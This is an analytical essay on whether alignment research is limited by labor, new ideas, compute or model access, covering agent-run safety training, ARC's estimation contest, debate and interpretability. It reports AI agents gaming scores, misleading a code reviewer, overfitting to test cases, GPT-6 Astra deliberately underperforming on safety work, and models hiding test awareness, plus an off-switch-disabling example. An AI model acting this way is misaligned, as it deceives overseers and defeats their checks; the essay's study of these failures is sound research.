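Chen and colleagues published a broader test in August 2026, covering ten alignment failures that included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they used a small open model that showed it and three to five benchmarks that measured it. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall.

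Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before they saw any results. A separate monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agents then trained the model, got a score, shared what they had found, and tried again.

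Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. That test was usually a separate benchmark, but for power seeking and privacy violations it was a held-out part of a benchmark the agents were already working on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and holds longer conversations with the model.

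Chen and colleagues found that the models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so Anthropic's summary is too generous in saying that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities. These methods passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Many of the methods therefore traded usefulness for safety, and a company would want a more exact measure of the loss before using them.

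### Against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and all of them had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

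The people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Being able to revise matters a lot because first attempts at training a model often fail for mundane reasons. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have worked after an afternoon of adjusting the settings. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest one also exaggerates how good the agents' method is.

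In the deception results, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the six human proposals. But the human figure is an average over single attempts, while each agent run contributed its best method out of many. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Both methods centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true.

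Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labor, not as a direct contest. In this division, people choose the benchmarks, agents find many promising methods, and people refine them.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

In a fairer test of human insight, the team gave the human ideas to the agents. Each of 30 new runs started from one idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully and try to improve, though they could move on if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

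The researchers then tried giving agents more varied ideas on the jailbreak problem. In some teams of five, each agent got a different human idea. In others, all five got the same idea or none. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team moved toward a single family of techniques. The teams given no ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

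The agents also converged on similar methods for the other failures. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work published in 2023. For power seeking, where a model grabs resources or influence it doesn't need, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

This seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. The most likely explanation is that the August problems already had good solutions in the literature. The agents read a survey of those solutions before they began, so a researcher's suggestion added little to what they knew. They still had to adapt a known technique to a particular model, test it and fix whatever broke. If so, these problems were labor-limited in the strict sense, because nobody needed a new approach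 to make progress on them.

A side experiment suggests that new approaches could still be useful. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches and let agents train a model only if an AI judge found the method surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the one for sycophancy was worse. Each failure had only one run, so the results show little more than that the familiar technique isn't always the best one available.

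There was less visible cheating than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some did more than one). The reported results include none of the flagged methods. This time the agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, which ruled out some of the easier ways to cheat. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did, so the low count may not hold for future agents.

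### A model close to release

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This version had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. The agent could only create training data, not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

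This is the strongest result in either study because the model is a real product, and the April method had made no measurable difference to one. But it is easy to overread, because the agent spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's production training wasn't aimed at that audit and has to deal with many problems besides the ten. So when Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, it is comparing a narrow job with a broad one. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that models go through for other tasks.

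### Where more hours stopped helping

If labor were the only limit, more agent-hours should keep producing better methods. In the August study, scores kept rising but more slowly, with runs reaching on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of their attempts. Some of the later improvement may not have been worth much, since a mid-ranked method for deception did as well as the winner in the Petri conversations. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so it remains unclear whether the benefit levels off.

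In one of the longer runs on larger models, twelve agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. They submitted their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and another 112 submissions produced nothing better. In a similar run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents found higher-scoring methods, one with a score of 48 against 21.6 for the official winner, but these made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The agents had a clear target and plenty of time left, but they didn't find a way to make the model much safer without also making it less helpful. Such a method may exist, and another week might have been enough to find it, but this result is what one would expect if the problem had started to require new ideas more than additional hours.

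Additional agent hours also helped little when people had given the agents too narrow a target. When one team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is reading), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The researchers saw the same pattern with jailbreaks. The agents produced fixes that worked more generally only after someone had collected several good benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways.

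Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of labor, because every extra agent came with extra computing power. Labor can reasonably be given most of the credit in the half-hour runs on one chip, but this is less clear in the week-long runs, where each of the twelve agents had eight high-end chips to itself. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and agents can't try hundreds of fixes for those in a weekend.

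*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposed a large benchmark to find out which other alignment tasks behave like the ones in these studies. It would collect safety research tasks with numerical results that anyone can check, such as finding a planted objective or making a small model resist jailbreaks. Smaller benchmarks cover parts of this, but nobody has built the full version. The full benchmark could show researchers which tasks they can give to which models. It might also expose a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, as OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing.

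Even with a very good score on such a benchmark, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, as frmsaul acknowledges. The case that labor is the limit is therefore strongest for safety training against failures that several good benchmarks already measure. It is reasonable but weaker for building evaluations, where a detailed human specification made so much difference, and for routine auditing, where the clearest successes involve behaviors that researchers had planted. Neither experiment tested failures that nobody has learned to measure, or the fuzzier judgment of whether a model is safe overall. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents making that judgment could produce badly misleading results even without intending sabotage.

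## Which agendas are waiting for new ideas?

Researchers in scalable oversight often can't yet say exactly what a solution would have to do. The same is true of work on getting a model to reveal what it knows, and even more of agent foundations. Anthropic considers the first two areas hard to supervise. It contrasts them with the ten failures that Claude agents worked on in August 2026, which it chose partly because public benchmarks already measured them.

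### What is an agent, and when can people correct one?

Researchers in agent foundations want a way to test whether a physical system, or the weights of a neural network, contains an agent, and to identify that agent's goal. The simplest definition of an agent, as anything that acts to get the highest possible score on some scale, rules nothing out, because even a falling rock gets the highest possible score on a scale that awards a point for falling. A better definition has to exclude the rock but include people, even though people are inconsistent and change their minds.

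A correctable system, one that lets its developers switch it off or change its goal, is just as hard to define. Imagine an agent that gets 10 points for finishing its job and none if someone switches it off first. If it sees a 20% chance of being switched off, it expects 8 points on average, and it can gain 2 by disabling the switch. A well-known proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent 10 points for being switched off as well. The agent then has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one or to put one in any new system it builds. If it gets even slightly more than 10 points for being switched off, it will try to make that happen. Researchers still lack a precise description of a system that treats its own goal as possibly mistaken, helps people correct it, and keeps doing so as it learns and builds other systems.

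It is hard to point to a result from 2025 or 2026 that settled any of these questions. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a "science of artificial minds". He also expects that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

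The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group founded by Paul Christiano, has the same gap in its plans. ARC would eventually need a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to. One of its researchers favors an AI that acts on the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But this AI could score well by influencing what the user later thinks, and nobody has an exact way to distinguish making the world better from making the user believe it is better. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, because few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on it.

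More labor would already help with some small parts of the work. Once someone has specified an agent and a simple world for it to act in, a competent mathematician or an AI can check whether the agent ever disables its off switch. Checks like this exposed the flaws in utility indifference, but they could only begin after someone had proposed it.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Researchers have stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge much more precisely. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives a version in which the model helps prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model may predict normal-looking footage even though its internal state reflects the burglary.

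Developers could train a "reporter" to read this internal state and answer questions such as whether the money is still there. They can only train it on cases where people know the answer. One kind of reporter would translate the model's internal state honestly. Another would answer with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two would give the same answers on every training case and differ only where people are wrong. The open problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the honest reporter.

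ARC looked for plausible cases in which each proposed method would fail. One proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, since a reporter that imitates people ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the possible worlds that fit the footage to describe. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't reveal what the model knows.

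The visitor to ARC found the problem philosophically sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. Related experiments study unsupervised elicitation, which tries to bring out a model's best answers without giving it correct ones to learn from. In 2026 Anthropic published stress tests of this approach on datasets designed to be more realistic. More workers could run and extend such tests, but the central case is hard to test because it involves questions to which people don't have correct answers, and a dataset needs them.

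### How a definition turned a puzzle into a contest

ARC has since moved to a related problem that is easier to state. Suppose a developer has a detector that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and wants to know how often the model would produce a catastrophic one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the detector goes off only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18, so a developer who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs. A developer who had noticed the three conditions could estimate the chance of each one separately, using about three million runs in total.

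ARC conjectures that using a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure, and that meets three requirements for any tolerance ε:

1. It takes no longer than roughly 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
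3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The first two requirements describe what random sampling achieves. At ε = 0.01, the estimator must match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them. ARC noticed a loophole in this first version, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. It now requires the estimator to answer questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large for the answers to be listed in advance.

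The third requirement still has no formal definition, but an example illustrates it. A network has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and a simple calculation predicts that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 of the billion or so possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimate of the average from sampling would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by 2^30, or about one ten-millionth, until someone gave a reason to expect the same result on the other inputs. Such extreme caution makes sense if a model might behave well only on the inputs that people think to test.

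The new goal seems to have helped. ARC reported that its conceptual progress in 2025 was the fastest that one of its researchers had seen since first joining as an intern in 2022, and credited this mostly to having a more specific goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, May 2026) showed in theory and in experiments that its method beats sampling for one simple kind of network, with random weights and very wide layers. The method broke down when the networks had many layers.

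Then ARC turned the remaining problem into a public contest with the platform AIcrowd. Contestants get a network's weights and a fixed amount of computation, and have to estimate the network's average output as accurately as possible. ARC encouraged them to use language models, partly to find out how far AI can get on a core research problem when progress can be scored.

Many people could now work on the problem at once, and they did. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) covers 67 forum topics from the first phase, which ended in the summer. Contestants began to reuse each other's code designs and sampling schemes, and one assembled a strong entry largely from parts that other teams had published. Another reported that language models had done almost all the research on an entry, including coming up with ideas, and listed 69 approaches that hadn't worked. At one point a model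 fitted the estimator to the public test cases, so the contestant had to add checks.

Competing on the score did not directly produce the kind of understanding ARC wanted. The best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, which closed in October, the organizers made the networks wider and halved the number of layers to give mechanistic methods a better chance. jamesrahenry reports that one team improved a mechanistic method, bringing its error to 77% below that of a version of Wu and colleagues' approach, but the error was still almost eight times that of a good sampling scheme.

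ARC also set aside prizes that don't depend only on the score. Under the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC's judges choose the method that most improves their understanding, and they are less interested in carefully tuned constants or opaque code written by AI. The score made entries easy to compare, but people still had to decide which ones contained a useful idea.

An insight-limited agenda can become labor-limited when someone finds a definition that captures part of the original worry and gives people a way to tell whether an attempt worked. Many people can then make attempts without first sharing the founder's intuitions. One part of ARC's agenda, the search for estimators, is now at this stage. ARC describes this search as extremely easy to do in parallel, since one academic can work on the networks behind chatbots while another works on a model from condensed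 matter physics.

ARC has turned the question of how to handle real-world data into bounded technical questions, though these currently require too much background to give to outsiders. Other parts of its agenda still need new ideas. ARC believes that whenever a trained network behaves in a way its estimators don't predict, some structure in the weights explains why, but it has no standard way to describe such structure and doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example. The part closest to the original latent-knowledge problem, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. ARC made progress by finding a better question, but answering it may not help with the original one.

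Clearer definitions have also made the agenda easier to criticize. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) objected that some facts have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If ARC accepts such facts as given, it might also have to accept "the model behaves well when asked" without explanation, and could then miss deception. By 2026 ARC had a bolder answer, which was to explain everything the network computes and take only facts about the outside data as given. That could well be too ambitious, but it is easier to test than the earlier position.

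In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He is fairly confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he thinks finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

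### What debate theory still lacks

Debate is further along than latent knowledge in that it started with a theorem. In 2018, theorists showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes extremely long. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step, which the judge can check without following the whole argument.

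Real debaters have limited computing power too, so a dishonest debater might present an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake. If the judge accepts "there must be an error somewhere" as a winning reply, correct long arguments will lose too.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, was the main theoretical response. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is, without having to find the faulty one. The honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for alignment have stable arguments. The theory also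 needs a usable account of human judges, who make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. The open problem is to determine for which questions the honest debater wins when both debaters have limited computing power and the judge has predictable biases.

Some of the remaining work can already be delegated to many workers. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), David Demitri Africa, whose team does and funds alignment research, gives the examples of building a debate protocol from a specification and proving new properties of a protocol under given assumptions. Judging whether those assumptions hold for real people and real arguments is much harder to delegate.

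Africa also reports that Google DeepMind's experimental work on debate went slowly despite strong teams and access to AI tools. AI judges on the same jury tended to make the same mistakes, and the researchers lacked benchmarks to improve against. Training was also difficult, because each move in a debate depends on earlier ones and the reward is rare and unreliable. These are partly engineering problems, so missing theory can't fully explain the slow progress. Debate probably needs both new ideas and a lot of skilled labor.

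### Africa's four categories

Africa sorts research tasks by how soon AI will take them over. He considers how easily people can check the result, how well they can specify the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines.

| Category | Example from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of evaluations on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months; well-specified theory may lag experimental work by 6–12 months |
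| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI handles tasks of about two days by October 2026 and four to five days by April 2027; theory may lag |
| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About a twofold gain; no sudden change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats deserve the most work | Probably the last to go |

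Africa thinks most of the agendas his team follows are stuck on formalization, and reports that researchers on three of the five say explicitly that they haven't found the right crisp questions. Five agendas are a small sample, and a team that favors theory will follow more agendas with this problem. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that even interpretability, which has many experimental methods, lacks a general logic for getting from results to formal claims about how a network works.

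The forecast for carrying out work that is already specified looks about right so far. In the August experiments, Claude agents implemented, tested and debugged safety methods for days with little human help. The forecast was too cautious about theory. The lag it predicted behind experimental work has not appeared for problems that someone has already stated exactly. Jack Clark relates that in November 2026 an AI system proved an open conjecture in quantum computing by the third day of a run, and a proof checker accepted every step.

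The 18-month forecast for formalization runs until September 2027, so it's too early to judge. So far the evidence mostly fits it. People chose ARC's principle and designed its contest before AI systems began raising the score, and Christiano expects that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" even while AI automates more of ARC's technical work. However, Africa calls his quantitative evidence thin and knows of no good benchmark for formalization, so AI could get much better at it before anyone measured the change. He was too cautious about theory and may be too cautious about formalization as well.

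There is even less evidence about strategic judgment. One person told Africa that people might not have better opinions than AI by the end of 2026, though he considered this highly speculative. People also disagree about whether this kind of judgment is necessary at all. Carlsmith thinks people could check the case that a system is safe through several independent lines of evidence. If so, much of the work would be gathering ordinary technical results, which AI can already help with. But judgment would still be needed if aligning very capable systems takes an argument that no person can follow.

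### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares has a more pessimistic explanation for why extra people don't help much. In 2023 he argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. People with the vision and drive to open up a promising direction usually choose a new one. John Wentworth's work, for example, didn't speed up Christiano's or Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Soares thought assistants and like-minded colleagues could perhaps double a leader's speed. He said he had tried several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, without success.

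Soares illustrated the worry with a deliberately crude model. If every vision would take 30 years of study to succeed, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first visionary started, no matter how many others joined. He considered it healthy for a young field to spread out like this, but it may take more time than anyone has.

The best mathematical reply to Soares's argument drops the assumption that every path takes equally long. If each visionary has the same chance of success every year and would take 30 years on average, ten working independently would wait only about three years on average for the first success, the same as a team whose work added up perfectly. But this assumes that success could come on the first day. If every path needs at least 10 years of study followed by a random wait averaging 20 years, ten visionaries would take about 12 years on average, and no number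 of them could take less than 10. Soares's argument survives in this weaker form, and its strength depends on how long the minimum period of study is.

Other critics pointed out that researchers can help each other without sharing a vision. Someone who enters the field today can read about many failed ideas and avoid spending years on them. Most directions may also fail, in which case the only way to find a good one is for people to try different ones. Both points seem right, though they support adding independent researchers more than adding assistants to an existing project.

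ARC provides evidence on both sides. Matolcsi worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. He kept putting this off because he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu saw the overall agenda. This is close to what Soares described, since a skilled researcher spent more than a year there and still couldn't explain the vision in a way that sounded right to its leaders. Yet in 2026, contestants who had never worked at ARC improved on each other's methods within weeks, because they only had to understand the estimation problem and how it was scored. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number of full-time researchers on this line of work at one to ten, so extra people could now make a large difference to the estimators. They would probably still have trouble building on the parts of ARC's plan that only a few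 people can explain.

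## Which agendas are limited by compute, model access or human data?

In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers had a working method for finding features in a language model, but no realistic way to find them all. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The team thought this was probably still orders of magnitude short of the full set. Finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than Anthropic had used to train the model.

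That is an obvious counterexample to the idea that alignment research needs little compute. But it applies to one method, and interpretability researchers now disagree about whether that much compute is necessary.

### The price of finding every feature

The method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. The autoencoder is trained to turn that activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the original activity from the list. Each number in the list corresponds to a feature. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. Compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so training ten times as many features for ten times as many steps requires a hundred times as much compute.

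Even the largest autoencoder missed many concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They had also examined only one layer. About 65% of the autoencoder's 34 million features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which means much of the compute was wasted.

Templeton and colleagues called the amount of compute required untenable and said the field needed much more efficient algorithms. They also had no principled way to tell a good set of features from a bad one, because the score they trained on was only a proxy for what they wanted. More compute would have found more features, but a better idea could have helped far more.

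Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without a second network. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. If this is right, much of the compute problem becomes a labor problem, since AI agents could run huge numbers of small experiments on the neurons.

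The neurons already work fairly well as practical tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used no extra training or labeled examples to pick out neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

Model size may still be a problem, even with no autoencoder to train. inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining every step would therefore mean explaining more in a larger model.

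Other new methods use a lot of compute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Both networks start as full copies of the model under study, which makes the method compute-intensive for the largest models.

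The goal has also changed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team now puts less weight on fully decomposing models and more on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. The 2024 estimate made interpretability look compute-limited because it assumed a particular method and goal, and researchers have since found reasons to drop both.

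### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Research on pretraining is more clearly limited by compute. Suppose researchers suspect that some kind of text in the pretraining data makes a model more likely to deceive its developers, and that later safety training hides the problem without removing it. Small models may be too weak to deceive anyone in the relevant way, so the researchers would have to pretrain two large models, one with the text and one without, put both through the later stages of training, and compare them.

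If that takes four months, they can do three rounds a year. Extra chips would let them test ten kinds of text in one round, but the second round would still have to wait for the results of the first. They are limited by how many runs they can afford and how long each run takes, and cheap AI labor doesn't provide more runs or make them faster. Agents could help by planning each round more carefully, or by finding a smaller experiment that predicts the large one's result. Someone would still have to run the large experiment at least a few times to check that the prediction holds.

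Studies of long agent activity have the same problem. Chen and colleagues warned that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and the straightforward way to find failures that appear on the fifth day is to run the model for five days. If a failure occurs in one run in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 runs, or 15,000 days of agent activity, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the roughly $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid to run an agent, this would cost about $1.4 million, and testing a fix would cost at least as much again. With enough chips, all the runs could happen at once, but the results would still take at least five days.

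Better experiment design could greatly reduce the compute needed. Agents might save the model's working state on the fourth day of a run and restart from there hundreds of times, or write a fake history of the first four days. With a fake history, the model might detect the fabrication or behave differently than it would after doing the work itself. Researchers would again need some full-length runs to check for these problems.

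### More chips for an agent that plans small experiments

An experiment in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers gave AI agents a topic, such as computer vision or interpretability, and let them choose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper. In the main study, each agent had one A6000, a workstation GPU. The researchers then had one agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, repeat the eight topics that need GPUs on much faster H100s, writing three papers per topic.

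AI reviewers, who could inspect the code and logs as well as the text, gave the original papers an average of 4.51 out of 10 and the new ones 4.26. Scores rose on three topics (including interpretability, by 0.11), fell on four and stayed the same on one. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute.

This is convincing for Codex but not for research in general. In the main study, Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, the fewest of the three agents, and 41% of its papers relied on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. A faster chip makes little difference to studies that small. Claude Code planned nearly twice as many experiments and spent about twice as long on each paper, so it might have made better use of the H100s, but the researchers didn't test it on them. OpenAI has also released stronger models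 since.

The drop means very little, because the strictest and most lenient AI reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average, more than ten times the difference between the two sets of papers. The paper also reports the hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in the description of the setup and eight in the results.

Extra chips do little for a team that can't think of experiments worth running. Better agents could think of more such experiments, so they would tend to make compute scarcer. The same study found that experiments took 67 to 83% of the agents' working time. If the figure is 80%, agents that did everything else instantly would be only 1.25 times as fast overall. The possible speedup is larger than that, because the experiment stage includes writing and fixing code, which faster agents could speed up.

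### How much compute safety research gets

Companies have rarely said how much compute their safety teams receive. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, and includes a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development carried out by AI took about 12%.

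Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the chips that serve customers, so safety research got less than 6% of it. If the July week was typical, safety research received at most $600 million that quarter, and possibly much less.

Outside researchers have far less compute. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, came with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about an hour and a half. An academic group with a share of those credits can fine-tune small models and study open ones, but it can't pretrain a model close to the frontier.

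A 6% share could mean that Anthropic's safety researchers wait in line for chips, or that most of their experiments are small and 6% covers them. Records of how long safety experiments wait, and of which ones researchers never propose because they would need too much compute, would better show whether they need more.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where the extra compute should come from. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which also gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers causes no delay. In the model's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption.

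These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, and the most important assumption is that compute used for safety research produces safety knowledge. In an agenda like agent foundations, more compute would produce very little. The result on timing is more useful, because a delay can give a four-month experiment time to finish, which more chips can't do.

AI labor also uses compute, both to run the agents and to run their experiments. In Chen and colleagues' longer runs, each agent had eight high-end chips, so a thousand such agents would need 8,000. A safety team with a fixed allocation would have to choose between more agents and larger experiments, whereas human researchers would leave the whole allocation for experiments.

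### What outsiders can and can't study

Compute is for sale to anyone with enough money, but access to a company's models depends on the company.

| What researchers have | What they can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A chat window or API | Test behavior, try jailbreaks, compare models | See anything the model computes but doesn't write |
| The weights | Read and alter internal activity, retrain the model | Find out when a behavior arose in training |
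| Checkpoints saved during training, and the training data | Trace a behavior to a stage of training or a kind of text | Study models the company is still developing |
| An unreleased model, or one without its safeguards | Look for dangers before a release | Study its internals, unless the company shares them too |

API access alone reveals less about a model than it used to. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method, which requires access to the model's internals, to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Someone with only an API would have seen good behavior and couldn't have told whether it would continue outside a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written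 reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As this continues, reading a model's text will reveal less, and research on hidden reasoning will depend more on access to internals.

In a 2025 auditing exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only through an API, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the result is what one would expect if access matters a lot.

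It is less clear how much outsiders lose by studying open models instead. Cammarata found similar neurons in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is no longer a serious obstacle. Even Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, used open-weight models, which lets anyone repeat their experiments. But testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the companies can tell whether these findings apply to models with unpublished designs, though testingthewaters expects at least some of them to.

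Methods don't always transfer, though it is reasonable to expect them to. The weak-to-strong method that made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4 had looked excellent on small open models, and an outside team couldn't have run the test that showed this. Withheld details can also make a claim impossible to check. Templeton and colleagues compared the compute needed to find every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with the compute needed to train it, but didn't report the model's size.

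Companies do give some outsiders access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran Claude models without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR. In September 2026 it said it would embed evaluators from several organizations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. These arrangements are mainly for checking the company's safety practices, so a graduate student who wants a frontier model's checkpoints to study how deception develops would still need to get access some other way.

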